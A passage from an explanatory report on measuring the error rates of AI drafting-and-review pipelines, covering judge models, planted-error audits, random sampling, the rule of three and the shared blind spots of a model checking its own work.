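The product judge's figures probably overstate its performance, because the researchers left out 26 scenes on which the labellers disagreed and used the same labels to choose the judge's design and to test it. They tuned it to catch as many faulty scenes as possible, since a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click. With a stricter setting, 71% of its flags would have been correct, but it would have caught only 15 of the 29 faulty scenes.

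The company still asks reviewers every question, including those where the judge found nothing. The script judge had passed the script in 60 of the 88 reviews where reviewers reported a problem with it. The median review took 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without, so the software added to the work. The study does not measure how many faults remain after editing and a second review, which is what a customer would care about.

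### Auditing a pipeline

An organisation can measure its own pipeline by planting errors in ordinary drafts before they go through the software and the reviewers. The reviewers don't know which drafts contain planted errors, and whoever planted them removes any that survive before release. The organisation counts how many planted errors the software flagged, how many of those the reviewers fixed and how many unflagged ones they found. These counts give the three shares in the formula for combined recall. If the organisation hides the flags on some of the drafts, it can also see whether flags distract reviewers from the rest of the text. Small tests give only rough estimates. If the pipeline catches 39 of 50 planted errors, its true recall on such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%.

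Planted errors can make recall look better than it is, partly because they often contradict other parts of the draft. The biggest problem may be that the checking model shares blind spots with the model that wrote the draft. Han cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when these came from outside. Recall measured on errors from another source would therefore be too high. Planting errors that the same AI system made in earlier work is better, though these include only errors that somebody noticed.

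Natural errors can be measured by taking a random sample of the claims that passed every stage and having an expert check them against their sources. The expert should not see the software's verdicts or the reviewer's notes. Mixing in some claims that failed prevents the expert from guessing that every claim passed.

If the expert finds no errors in *n* claims, the rule of three gives an upper limit. The chance of a clean sample when a share *p* of claims is wrong is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so with 95% confidence the error rate is below roughly:

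3 / *n*

If an expert checks a sample of 300 claims and finds no errors, that puts the error rate below 1%. If the expert finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of claims checked. These limits assume that the expert misses nothing. An expert who catches only 60% of errors would have to check 500 claims and find no errors to support the same 1% limit. The choice of auditor can matter a great deal. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-written medical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. A sample of 300 claims from three reports is weaker evidence than 300 from a hundred reports, because errors in one report tend to have a common cause.

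Checking a random sample is a good way to estimate an error rate but a poor way to remove errors. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), perfect audits of a random 40% of items lowered the lasting error level only from 0.25 to 0.22, because most of the audits went to items that the verifier already judged correctly. Using four verifiers with separate blind spots, and rejecting an item if any of them rejected it, lowered the level to 0.14. Random samples are also slow to reveal a change in how people review. In the 50-error case, careful reading leaves 11 errors in 1,000 claims and hurried reading leaves 21. A sample of 300 claims would contain about three errors after careful reading and about six after hurried reading. That difference could easily be chance, so planted errors are a better way to compare the two.

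The rule of three also shows how much evidence an organisation needs before it stops checking. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that showing an error rate below the 0.85% threshold takes 352 error-free audited drafts, all on the same kind of task. The drafting model in its experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. Under the costs in that experiment, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the firm in the scenario could have skipped the review, although it could know this only because someone had checked all 140 briefs.
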